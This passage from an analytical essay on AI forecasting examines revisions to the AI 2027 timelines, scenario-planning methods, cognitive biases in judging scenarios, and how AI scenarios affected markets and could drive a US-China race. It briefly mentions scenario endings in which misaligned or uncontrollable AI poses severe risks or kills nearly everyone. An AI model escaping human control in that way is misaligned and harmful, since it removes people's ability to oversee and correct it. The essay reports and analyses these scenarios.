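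Later events also support part of the critique. In July 2025, Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) conceded that forecasting from task lengths has "huge weaknesses". One is that people disagree strongly about the acceleration, which can produce vastly different dates.

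Their preferred replacement uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift would be 2 in August 2026, that full automation would require an uplift of 20, and that the uplift minus one would double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts full automation in spring 2028. The target is easier to define than a task length, but the present uplift is hard to measure. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated it at about 4 on average, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low.

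### How the authors' dates moved

The table gives each author's median forecast for when AGI will arrive. The figures up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project. The April 2026 figures are approximate because the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the change only as about a year and a half sooner.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
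| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Both men moved their dates later for nine months, then began to move them earlier. The April 2026 revision followed faster growth in METR's task lengths and the commercial success of coding agents. The August revision moved the dates slightly earlier again. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of estimating when coding would be automated, based on task length, uplift and company revenue, gave nearly the same answer. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because he guessed the inputs to all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a footnote that its authors may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

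The August update also changed what the dates mean. Until then the authors had not settled whether they were predicting what would happen or what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Their forecasts are now conditional on no deliberate slowdown, so if governments or companies impose a serious one, a late arrival will not count against the forecasts. A warning that prompts such a slowdown therefore no longer makes the forecast wrong, but the change also makes the new dates hard to compare with the old ones.

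Then, in November 2026, the predicted dates became much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. The update defines this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest on the team, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

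Their main reason was a METR investigation of Anthropic. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on a combined score from many tests. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

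In August, the most aggressive version of their model gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If METR's estimate is right, this counts heavily against the model. The authors acknowledged this and began looking for the fault. A story usually cannot fail as clearly as a probability forecast can. The new forecast, though, rests largely on evidence from one company, and outsiders cannot check all of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi's blog summary of the METR report, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help most in judging whether the acceleration will last.

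Other readers of the evidence were less sure. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were now treating a possibility as the expected outcome. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared AI 2027 with OpenAI's data on the real tasks its AI completes inside the company. He found that the length of tasks the AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied. His data come mostly from OpenAI and Google, and METR's from Anthropic, so they could both be correct. Progress on tests may also be speeding up while progress on messier work is not, in which case the November dates are too early.

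Over nineteen months, Kokotajlo's best guess moved about two and a half years later and then roughly back. He has been open about each change, and a forecaster ought to respond to evidence. But readers should expect the current date to change too, and should pay more attention to the spread of dates than to its middle.

### Other forecasts of the same thing

Other groups' central dates range from the 2030s to the next century, and some of the difference comes from definitions. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation requires employers to actually use the machines. Rewording a question could move the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stayed the same.

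Users of the forecasting site Metaculus likewise expect "weakly general AI" to arrive before the "first general AI system". The weaker milestone requires a system to pass a short list of tests, while the stronger one also requires it to control a robot that can assemble a model car. The AI Futures Project's definition differs from both because it covers only cognitive work but requires performance at the level of top experts.

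Sarma and colleagues report that substantial disagreement remains even among people who share a definition and the same information, including colleagues with similar training. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, define AGI in the same way and use the same model, but in April 2026 their medians were still about four years apart. Each chooses his own inputs for the model. Kokotajlo, for instance, thought that METR's task lengths were doubling every 4 months, while Lifland thought it was every 4.5. Those medians predate the METR report on Anthropic, after which both men expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

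Outside the project, Redwood Research estimated about a 6% chance of powerful AI by early 2027. AI 2027 reflected views near the early end of a very wide range of forecasts, so readers would have been wrong to take it as the view of forecasters in general.

### Scenarios as planning tools

Most professional scenario writers do not claim to predict anything. The method goes back to Herman Kahn, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in the 1950s. Kahn wrote out possible paths to war step by step so that officials would think about decisions they preferred to avoid. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as imagined sequences of events that draw attention to causes and decision points. Such a scenario succeeds if it exposes a decision that planners had overlooked, whether or not the events occur.

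Pierre Wack brought the method to the oil company Shell, where he is famous for preparing managers for a possible oil shock before the one in 1973. In *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), he argued that scenarios have to change how managers see the world, and that managers gain little from scenarios that only restate their uncertainties. He wanted planners to separate what was already bound to happen from what was still open. He preferred a small set of scenarios, with one that spelled out the managers' existing assumptions and others that challenged them.

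Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar for AI in their RAND report, advising officials to use forecasts to structure planning rather than optimise around a single date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is, because it is plausible, would matter enormously and takes a long time to prepare for. They also suggest deciding in advance which observations should trigger a rethink, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks. They note that a probability alone is of limited use, because an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still does not know whether she could do anything to change that chance.

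The UK Government Office for Science followed this tradition in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which presents five futures. They differ in six respects, including how fast AI improves, how many people lose their jobs to it and how much countries cooperate. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected. "Take-Off" is the closest to AI 2027. In it, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks by 2030, misaligned systems pose severe risks, and developers neglect safety because they are racing. Estimating the likelihood of each future was outside the report's scope, and the office warns that the real future will mix elements of all five.

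It also left out any response by the UK government, so that departments could test their own policies against each scenario. This avoids much of the problem of forecasts changing their own outcomes, because the scenarios don't predict what their main readers will do. AI 2027 could not do the same, since its plot depends on what the US government and the AI companies decide.

Choosing which scenarios to include introduces biases of its own. The think tank CFG began with nine yes-or-no questions about AI, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, which gave 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types. The discards included futures in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. CFG says it removed these because they matter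 less for policy than futures with misuse, not because they are unlikely. That is sensible for planning, but it means the share of published futures that go badly reflects CFG's selection and can't be used to estimate how likely a bad outcome is.

The planning tradition justifies many uses of AI 2027. For example, an official can rehearse a response to the theft of a model's weights without believing the scenario's date for it. But the tradition does not justify AI 2027's claim to predictive accuracy, which Kahn and Wack would not have needed to make. Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted AI 2027 to be as vivid as a planning scenario and also to be taken seriously as a forecast. Some critics dislike this combination. The researcher Saffron Huang objected that AI 2027 makes bad outcomes seem unavoidable.

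### Whether scenarios should come with probabilities

Climate scientists have argued over whether scenarios should come with probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that policymakers need to know how likely severe warming is and will make up their own figures if experts don't provide them. Many, he argued, would probably treat all the scenarios as equally likely, so the apparent risk would depend on how many high-emission scenarios the panel had included.

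Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to produce the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that scientists can assign probabilities to natural processes, which they can observe repeatedly, but that emissions depend on choices people have not yet made. In their view, assigning a probability to a future society would give a false impression of knowledge and could lead policymakers to plan for the middle of the range and ignore the rest.

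Later experience mostly bears out Schneider's worry. Researchers and journalists came to treat one very high emissions pathway from a later set as "business as usual", until Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that it had become increasingly implausible. Readers had assumed a probability that the pathway's creators never gave. Something similar happened with AI 2027. It stated its uncertainty, but its title gave readers a date to focus on.

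Grübler and Nakicenovic still had a point about choices. Conditional forecasts, like those proposed for Covid-19, partly answer both objections, because an expert can estimate how much warming a given level of emissions would cause without predicting the emissions. But the official can't know her overall risk until someone judges how likely each level of emissions is.

### Why detail convinces

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more likely, because every future that contains the longer story also contains the shorter one. Yet people often judge the more detailed story to be more likely, an error Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known experiment, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination and social justice. They then chose whether it was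 more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail made the second option fit Linda better, and people seem to have judged how well each option fit her instead of how probable it was.

Other experiments in the paper are more relevant to forecasts. Some students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for a flood with no cause given and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake, because the earthquake gave people a cause they could picture.

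Professional analysts made the error too. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants at an international congress on forecasting, most of them professional analysts. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. Both groups gave low figures, but the second group's were significantly higher. Each participant saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The invasion gave the second group a reason for relations to break down.

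AI 2027 gives reasons like this throughout. The claim that a committee will let a dangerous AI keep running sounds strange on its own, but readers who reach the vote already know about the stolen model and the two-month lead, so the decision seems natural. Yet each of those details should lower their estimate of the full sequence, because it is one more thing that has to happen.

A related effect appears when people divide a possibility into parts. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students for the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their averages added up to 73%. Naming the parts reminded them of possibilities they might otherwise have neglected.

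Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political experts' predictions, tested whether scenarios have this effect on specialists. In experiments reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts judged the chances of several possible futures for Canada and for Japan, such as Quebec leaving Canada or staying in it. They then worked through detailed scenarios leading to each one. Their estimates rose for many of the futures, including ones that couldn't both happen, so the totals came to more than 100%. The experts who were open to many different ideas, which usually made them the best forecasters, inflated their estimates more than those who relied on one big theory, because they were more willing to imagine each story and so more likely to believe it.

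These results are a good reason to distrust how plausible AI 2027 feels, but they don't show that its readers end up with estimates that are too high. The students who attributed 58% of American deaths to natural causes were guessing too low, since the true figure at the time was about 90%, and naming specific causes brought estimates closer to the truth. Similarly, someone who had never thought about AI automating its own research might have started with an estimate near zero, and a vivid story could have improved it. The experiments also used a sentence or a short exercise, so we can't infer from them how large the effect of a book-length scenario is.

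Tversky and Kahneman found that people make fewer errors about combined events when asked for counts instead of percentages. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack, 65% of people gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100 belonged to each group, only 25% did. Readers can apply this method to AI 2027 by imagining 100 futures that begin in April 2025 and estimating in how many of them AI takes over coding by March 2027. They can then estimate in how many of those China has already stolen the leading model, and in how many of that smaller group a committee votes to carry on.

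## Effects on investors

An AI scenario can indirectly change how much AI gets built. If it leads enough investors to raise or lower their estimates of what some companies will earn, their trades move those companies' share prices. The companies don't gain or lose money immediately, because the payment for a traded share goes to the investor who sold it. But when a company needs money, a higher share price lets it raise a given sum by selling fewer new shares, and it can usually borrow more cheaply. It can then buy chips and datacentres, which may make its AI improve sooner.

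Fear can deprive a company of money through the same steps in reverse, but that company may not be the one building AI. A reader who expects AI to destroy software firms will sell her software shares and may well put the proceeds into AI companies.

The early steps are easy to observe because exchanges publish prices continuously. The later steps take months, and by then many other things have influenced the company. The best-documented case of an AI scenario affecting investors is therefore about prices.

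### The Citrini scenario

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research posted "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on its Substack, free to read. Citrini is a New York firm of about ten people that sells investment research to subscribers. Its founder, James van Geelen, was known for betting against Silicon Valley Bank a few months before it collapsed. The firm developed the idea with a friend, Alap Shah, and wrote it as a memo from June 2028 looking back on an economic crash. In the preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces, Citrini calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction" and says it is meant to model a possibility that others had neglected. That purpose makes it closer to the planning scenarios of Kahn and Wack than to AI 2027.

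In the story, AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies spend the savings on more AI, which lets them lay off more people. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the consequences. Formerly well-paid workers stop paying their mortgages. Software companies default on billions of dollars of debt because their customers now use coding agents to build their own software. Output keeps growing, but the income goes to the owners of computing power rather than to ordinary consumers. The essay's term for this is "Ghost GDP". By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 high.

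Citrini also named companies that would suffer, many of them middlemen. Its main example was the food-delivery company DoorDash. In the scenario, coding agents make it so easy to launch a delivery app that dozens of rivals appear within weeks and pass 90% to 95% of the delivery fee to the drivers. Payment companies such as Visa and Mastercard lose business because AI agents find ways to avoid their fees.

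Share prices fell on Monday 23 February. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* gives the index figures and the figure for IBM below. *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down* (DePorre, 2026) gives the falls in finance, payments and delivery shares, and *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) gives those for the three software firms.

| Index or company | Fall on 23 February 2026 |
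|---|---|
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 1.7% (822 points) |
| S&P 500 | 1.0% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 1.1% |
| DoorDash, American Express, KKR, Blackstone | More than 8% each |
| Uber, Mastercard, Visa, Capital One, Apollo | At least 3% each |
| Datadog, CrowdStrike, Zscaler | More than 9% each |
| IBM | 13.2% |

Reports differ slightly on how far individual companies' shares fell. *Az AI-ról szóló friss jelentés újabb eladási hullámot indított az amerikai tőzsdéken* (2026), from the Hungarian financial site Portfolio.hu, puts the falls in DoorDash, American Express and Blackstone at more than 7%.

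### How much of the fall the essay caused

IBM's fall, its worst in a day since 2000, had another cause. Anthropic announced the same day that its coding tool could help companies modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that banks still use widely. IBM earns a lot from the machines and services that keep those programs running. It is one of only 30 companies in the Dow, so its fall caused part of the index's fall.

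There was also plenty of political news, some of which the economist Krugman lists in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*: the Supreme Court had ruled most of President Trump's tariffs illegal, Trump had responded with new ones, the European Union had suspended work on its trade deal with the US, and people feared an American attack on Iran. Krugman says only that the essay may have played a role. For more than a month, investors had also been selling shares in companies that looked vulnerable to AI. According to Portfolio.hu, the selling had already spread from software to wealth management, logistics, insurance broking and several other industries.

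The best evidence that the essay affected share prices is that DoorDash, one of the companies it named, fell about eight times as far as the S&P 500. Tariffs and a possible war don't explain that difference, because they are bad for most companies. Nor does a tool for updating COBOL, which is no threat to a food-delivery company. But Citrini had picked companies that looked vulnerable to AI, and some of them might have fallen that Monday anyway. The essay very probably caused part of the fall in the companies it named, but how much it contributed to the fall in the whole market is much harder to estimate.

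Economists usually use an event study for this sort of problem. They estimate how a share would normally have moved with the market, subtract that from how it actually moved around the event, and call the difference the abnormal return. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) did this for several AI-related events. Its clearest result was for 24 February, measured from one trading day before to one day after, a period that includes the Monday of the falls. The paper interprets the pattern as investors worrying less about what AI tools could do in theory and more about which firms would have to reorganise around old technology.

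The method removes most of the effect of tariffs, because they moved the whole market. It can't separate the essay's effect from that of Anthropic's COBOL announcement, and a pattern involving old technology fits the announcement at least as well as the essay. The study was not designed to test the essay.

It is also difficult to choose which days' price changes to measure. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares how markets responded to two Chinese AI models. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after usage data and outside analyses had circulated. Measuring only the release date would have missed most of the reaction. The timing is clearer for the Citrini essay, because prices fell in the first trading session after it appeared.

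The shares and indexes that had fallen on Monday rebounded with the broader market on Tuesday, according to NDTV Profit's *Citrini Founder Shocked His AI Prediction Spurred Stocks Selloff*. Van Geelen told reporters that he would not have made the essay free if he had expected it to move shares. His firm had no bets against the companies named in the essay, although potential customers did get in touch. He thought the essay had given already anxious investors something to focus on.

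Claudio Irigoyen, an economist at Bank of America, compared the selling to a bank run that starts with an unfounded rumour. *The week the AI scare turned real* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he blamed "crowded positioning and multiple equilibria", meaning that too many investors held the same shares and that more than one price could sustain itself. An investor who thought the essay absurd could still sensibly sell if she expected others to, just as a depositor who doubts a rumour about his bank could sensibly withdraw his money if he expected a run. The comparison is imperfect, because a share that falls too far attracts buyers, whereas a bank that runs out of cash has to close.

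### From share prices to unemployment

US unemployment was 4.3% in January 2026. In a workforce of about 170 million, a rise to 10.2% would put roughly 10 million more people out of work. A one-day fall in share prices does not cause job losses on that scale. The essay's forecast would fulfil itself only if the essay persuaded managers to replace their staff with AI, or kept share prices low for so long that companies had to cut jobs to survive.

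The essay's forecast seemed to start coming true the same week. On Thursday Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, announced that he was cutting its workforce by 40% and said that AI tools had changed what it means to run a company. Block's shares rose nearly 14% the next day. Dorsey is unlikely to have planned a cut of that size in the four days since the essay appeared, so the essay probably didn't cause it. The rise in the share price matters more, because other chief executives could see that investors would reward them for doing the same, though they would have seen that without Citrini's essay too.

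Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal of the essay, written by its strategist Frank Flight. He pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before and that the share of people using AI daily at work had barely changed. He argued that AI might improve itself quickly, but businesses usually adopt new technology slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. He also argued that replacing office workers on the scale Citrini described would require vastly more computing power. Demand would push up the price of that computing power until AI cost more than people for some tasks, and businesses would stop replacing people in those tasks.

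Flight objected mainly to the economics. If AI makes companies more productive, prices fall and people can buy more. For total spending to collapse as Citrini described, workers' income would have to collapse and the owners of capital would have to spend none of their extra profits. Krugman largely agreed. He thought AI could cause a recession only if the people and firms who lost out were so deeply in debt that they had to cut spending by more than the winners increased theirs, and he saw no evidence of this. Citrini's scenario relies on that exception, since its crisis spreads through mortgages and corporate loans.

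Some commentators thought the critics were too confident. Paul Kedrosky, a technology analyst, pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period of early British industrialisation when output per person grew but wages stagnated. That precedent makes Citrini's unequal growth more believable, but it is not an example of growth causing a crash. Flight's figures on job advertisements from early 2026 are evidence that a collapse had not already begun, but they provide little evidence about 2028.

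AI shares fell sharply in October 2026, the month from which the crash in Citrini's story is measured, but the reported reasons were nearly the opposite of Citrini's. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) reports that investors feared a slowdown in AI development, partly because of comments that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had made in September. More recently, investors had worried about AI firms' debts, a change of chief executive at the chipmaker Nvidia, and whether Democratic gains in the midterm elections would hinder datacentres. Anyone who checked only the date would credit Citrini with foreseeing a fall that had different causes. If the reporting is right, the September comments are also a better example than Citrini's essay of statements leading investors to take money out of AI. The people who made them could slow AI development, so investors had good reason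 to react.

### A formula that changed prices for longer

The formula for pricing stock options that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973 had a more lasting effect than Citrini's essay, and market prices came to match it for a time. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. The formula calculates the option's price from the share's current price, the fixed price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility (how much its price tends to swing). Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo studied what happened next in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (2003).

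The Black-Scholes formula did not match option prices well at first. A securities trader told MacKenzie and Millo that when the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973, options cost perhaps 30% to 40% more than the formula implied. Traders who trusted the formula could sell options that looked too expensive and buy ones that looked too cheap, and their trades moved prices towards the formula's values.

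Researchers can measure how well the formula fits market prices by working backwards from an option's price to the volatility that would justify it, since volatility is the only input they can't observe directly. A share has only one volatility over a given period, so if the formula is right, all the options on it that expire on the same date should imply the same volatility, whatever their fixed price. A graph of implied volatility against fixed price should therefore be a flat line. Mark Rubinstein, a finance professor, found that the line for options on the S&P 500 was close to flat before the crash of October 1987 and sloped steeply afterwards, because options that pay out in a crash had become much more expensive than the formula predicted. Under the formula's assumptions, the fall in S&P 500 futures on 19 October 1987 had a probability of about 1 in 10^160, so traders had good reason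 to stop relying on the formula for crashes.

The formula fitted prices poorly, then well, then poorly again. If it had only described how markets already worked, it should have fitted from the start, so the improvement is evidence that using it changed prices. But trading also became cheaper and easier in those years, which made the formula's assumptions more realistic, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

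The formula had two advantages over an AI scenario in making its predictions come true. First, it gave traders an exact price for every option, and those who used it had a reason to continue because they made money as market prices moved towards the formula's prices. Citrini's essay gave no correct price for DoorDash, and an investor who sold on Monday evening missed Tuesday's rebound. Second, the formula predicted prices, which traders set themselves. Traders cannot create the superhuman coder in an AI scenario by buying and selling.

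### A forecaster with a hedge fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund is an unusually clear case of a forecast leading to investment. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, an account he disputes. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027 and that companies would be building trillion-dollar computing clusters by the end of the decade. Later that year he started a fund of the same name. It began with about $225 million, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site, and its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the fund had grown to $1.5 billion by October 2025. Aschenbrenner had predicted huge demand for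 chips, electricity and datacentres, and investors gave him money to bet on it.

His bets did not simply follow the essay, though. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) reviews the holdings that the fund reported to the US regulator for that quarter. Of $13.68 billion in positions, $8.46 billion were options that gain value when a share falls, and they covered nearly every major AI chip company. (Both figures count options at the value of the shares they cover, not at what the fund paid for the options.) The fund was also investing in bitcoin mining companies that were converting their sites to host AI. A reader who bought chip shares because of the essay could have been holding shares that its author was betting against.

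The fund gained 193% in 2025 and another 439% in the first half of 2026. It had borrowed enough to hold about four dollars of shares for every dollar of its investors' money, so a 25% fall in the shares would wipe the investors out. When AI hardware shares dropped in July, the fund's banks demanded more collateral. *AI“神童”折戟华尔街* cites a Financial Times report that the fund had to sell about $16 billion of shares within a day. The buyer was the hedge fund Citadel. Many of those shares rose by 20% or more on the day of the sale.

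The fund lost 67% in July. It lost 65% over the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year, according to Aschenbrenner's letter to investors, as reported in BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026). Someone who had invested $100 at the start of the year had $539 at the end of June and about $189 at the end of September.

Van Geelen told reporters that he liked finance because nobody can say you are wrong if your returns show you are right. Aschenbrenner's investments went from gains to losses within about a month. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* points out that companies are building the datacentres and power supplies he predicted. The losses came from borrowing and bad timing. Neither they nor the earlier gains are strong evidence of whether his essay is right.

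Aschenbrenner has since bet on AI again, this time without borrowing. Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026) lists the holdings the fund reported in a filing for 30 September. Its largest reported shareholding was about $441 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power. It had smaller stakes in CleanSpark, IREN, Bitdeer and Fermi, and options that would pay off if shares in the power company Bloom Energy, the datacentre company Nebius or memory-chip makers rose. SharonAI fell 58% in October, and the fund's other reported holdings fell too, but the filing does not show whether he still owned them. The fund also has private investments, and in July it kept a stake in Anthropic worth about $5 billion.

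Because he is both forecaster and investor, he loses money if he is wrong, which suggests that he believes what he predicts. But he also gains if other investors come to believe his forecasts, whether or not they are true, provided he sells before they change their minds. In his letter of 24 November he told his investors that the leading AI companies could together have more than $1 trillion in annual revenue by the end of 2027, and that the market had priced in only a fraction of the progress he expected. In July he had invited investors to add money by 1 August, days before the forced sale. His forecasts are also reasons to invest in his fund, so readers have good reason to check them against other people's, although none of this shows that he was insincere.

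The fund probably did less to speed up AI than its size suggests. When it bought shares on an exchange, the money normally went to other investors, not the companies. Private investments are more likely to have paid for computing power, because private companies often sell new shares directly to their backers.

### Whether AI 2027 helps companies raise money

No public record appears to show anyone investing in AI because of AI 2027. But a blogger who wrote a detailed critique of the scenario argues that it helps AI companies raise money, and reads it as a variation on OpenAI's business plan. The scenario's fictional company, OpenBrain, stays ahead of its rivals, gains much of their computing power in the slowdown ending, and has enormous revenue and a soaring valuation. An investor who believed this would want shares in the real company most like OpenBrain, which the critic thinks most readers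 will assume is OpenAI.

AI 2027 could encourage investment in AI even though OpenBrain's product kills nearly everyone in one of its two endings. An investor can act on the predicted growth and ignore the warning, and avoiding AI shares would not protect her from extinction. A warning that a technology could take over the world also implies that it will be very powerful.

The timing of investments in OpenAI is evidence against AI 2027 having had a large effect on investors. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023. OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, then the largest ever for a private technology company, on 31 March 2025, three days before AI 2027 came out. Investors were clearly willing to put money into the prospect of AGI before the scenario was published. It could still have influenced later rounds, and good evidence of that would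 be an internal investment memo that relied on it or a company using it in a pitch. The critic mainly shows that the story suits OpenAI's interests, which doesn't establish that it helped raise money.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a broader explanation of why investors fund AGI. Ordinary hype is about a particular product and fades if the product disappoints. "Deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some vague future time, so nobody can check it now and investment continues. On this account, AGI's vague definition helps raise money. People disagree about what AGI is, what it will do, when it will arrive and how it will make a profit, so each investor can imagine the version she hopes for. Investment then makes the promise look more credible, which attracts more investment. Fear can also attract investment, because investors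 who believe they are protecting humanity can treat a risky bet as a moral duty.

This plausibly describes some fundraising, but the paper is theoretical. It interprets statements by AI leaders and does not measure whether vaguer promises attract more money. Belsunces Gonçalves also describes AGI as a horizon that keeps receding, but one of his examples only weakly supports this. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In 2025 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expected it to begin in about 2030. The two statements are not exactly comparable, but the dates differ by only about two years, although the statements were made fourteen years apart.

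The theory doesn't fit AI 2027 well, because investors can soon check its prediction that a superhuman coder will arrive in March 2027. It applies better to company leaders who talk about AGI without defining it. These leaders also make their predictions directly to potential investors, so they have probably influenced fundraising much more than AI 2027 has.

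## Effects on governments

Governments can change AI development faster than investors can. They can ban the sale of chips, pay for datacentres, force companies to merge or order them to stop. In AI 2027, the US and Chinese governments do several of these things, mostly because each fears that the other will build superintelligence first. Officials in both countries can read the forecast, so it could help start the race it describes.

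### How a predicted race can start one

Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing and restraint, which means developing AI slowly enough to test it properly. The table gives invented values for the four possible results, with the American value first. Higher values are better.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

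If the US is sure that China will hold back, restraint is worth 4 and racing only 3, so the US holds back too. If it is sure that China will race, racing is worth 1 and restraint 0, so it races. The same goes for China. Either mutual restraint or mutual racing can therefore last, even though both countries prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt.

In practice, neither government is sure what the other will do. If American officials think there is a probability q that China will race, restraint is worth 4(1 − q) to them on average and racing is worth 3(1 − q) + q, so racing is better once q is above one half. Suppose they start with q at 40%. Restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2, so they hold back. Then a convincing forecast of an AI race raises their estimate to 60%. Restraint is now worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so they start building datacentres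 and cutting off China's chips. Chinese officials who had doubted the forecast see this, raise their own estimate that America will race, and race too. The Americans conclude that they were right about China all along, an example of what Merton called a "reign of error".

Neither government has to believe the forecast to act on it, just as depositors may join a run on a bank they think is sound. An American official who thinks the forecast is nonsense may still worry that officials in Beijing believe it, or that they expect Washington to believe it. A famous public forecast is riskier in this respect than a secret one because each government knows the other has seen it.

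This argument depends on the values in the table. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, so both would race with or without a forecast.

A forecast can also change how officials value the outcomes. In AI 2027's race ending, the leading country ends up with an AI it can't control. Suppose this persuades American officials that racing alone is worth only 2. Racing is then better only if q is above two-thirds, so at 60% they would choose restraint, by 1.6 to 1.4. The same story can therefore make officials more willing to race if they remember the parts that lead them to expect China to race, or less willing if they remember the danger of building an AI they can't control.

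Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised this worry years before AI 2027, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of talking about an AI race from the dangers of the race itself and of someone winning it. They argued that the talk alone could do harm by making people feel they had to hurry, cut corners on safety and treat possible partners as rivals. They wanted AI researchers to describe the technology as something countries could develop together. They did not measure whether race talk had changed any government's actions.

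### Which officials have used AI 2027

An official may have read AI 2027, cited it, or made a decision because of it. Only the last would affect AI development, and it is the hardest to document.

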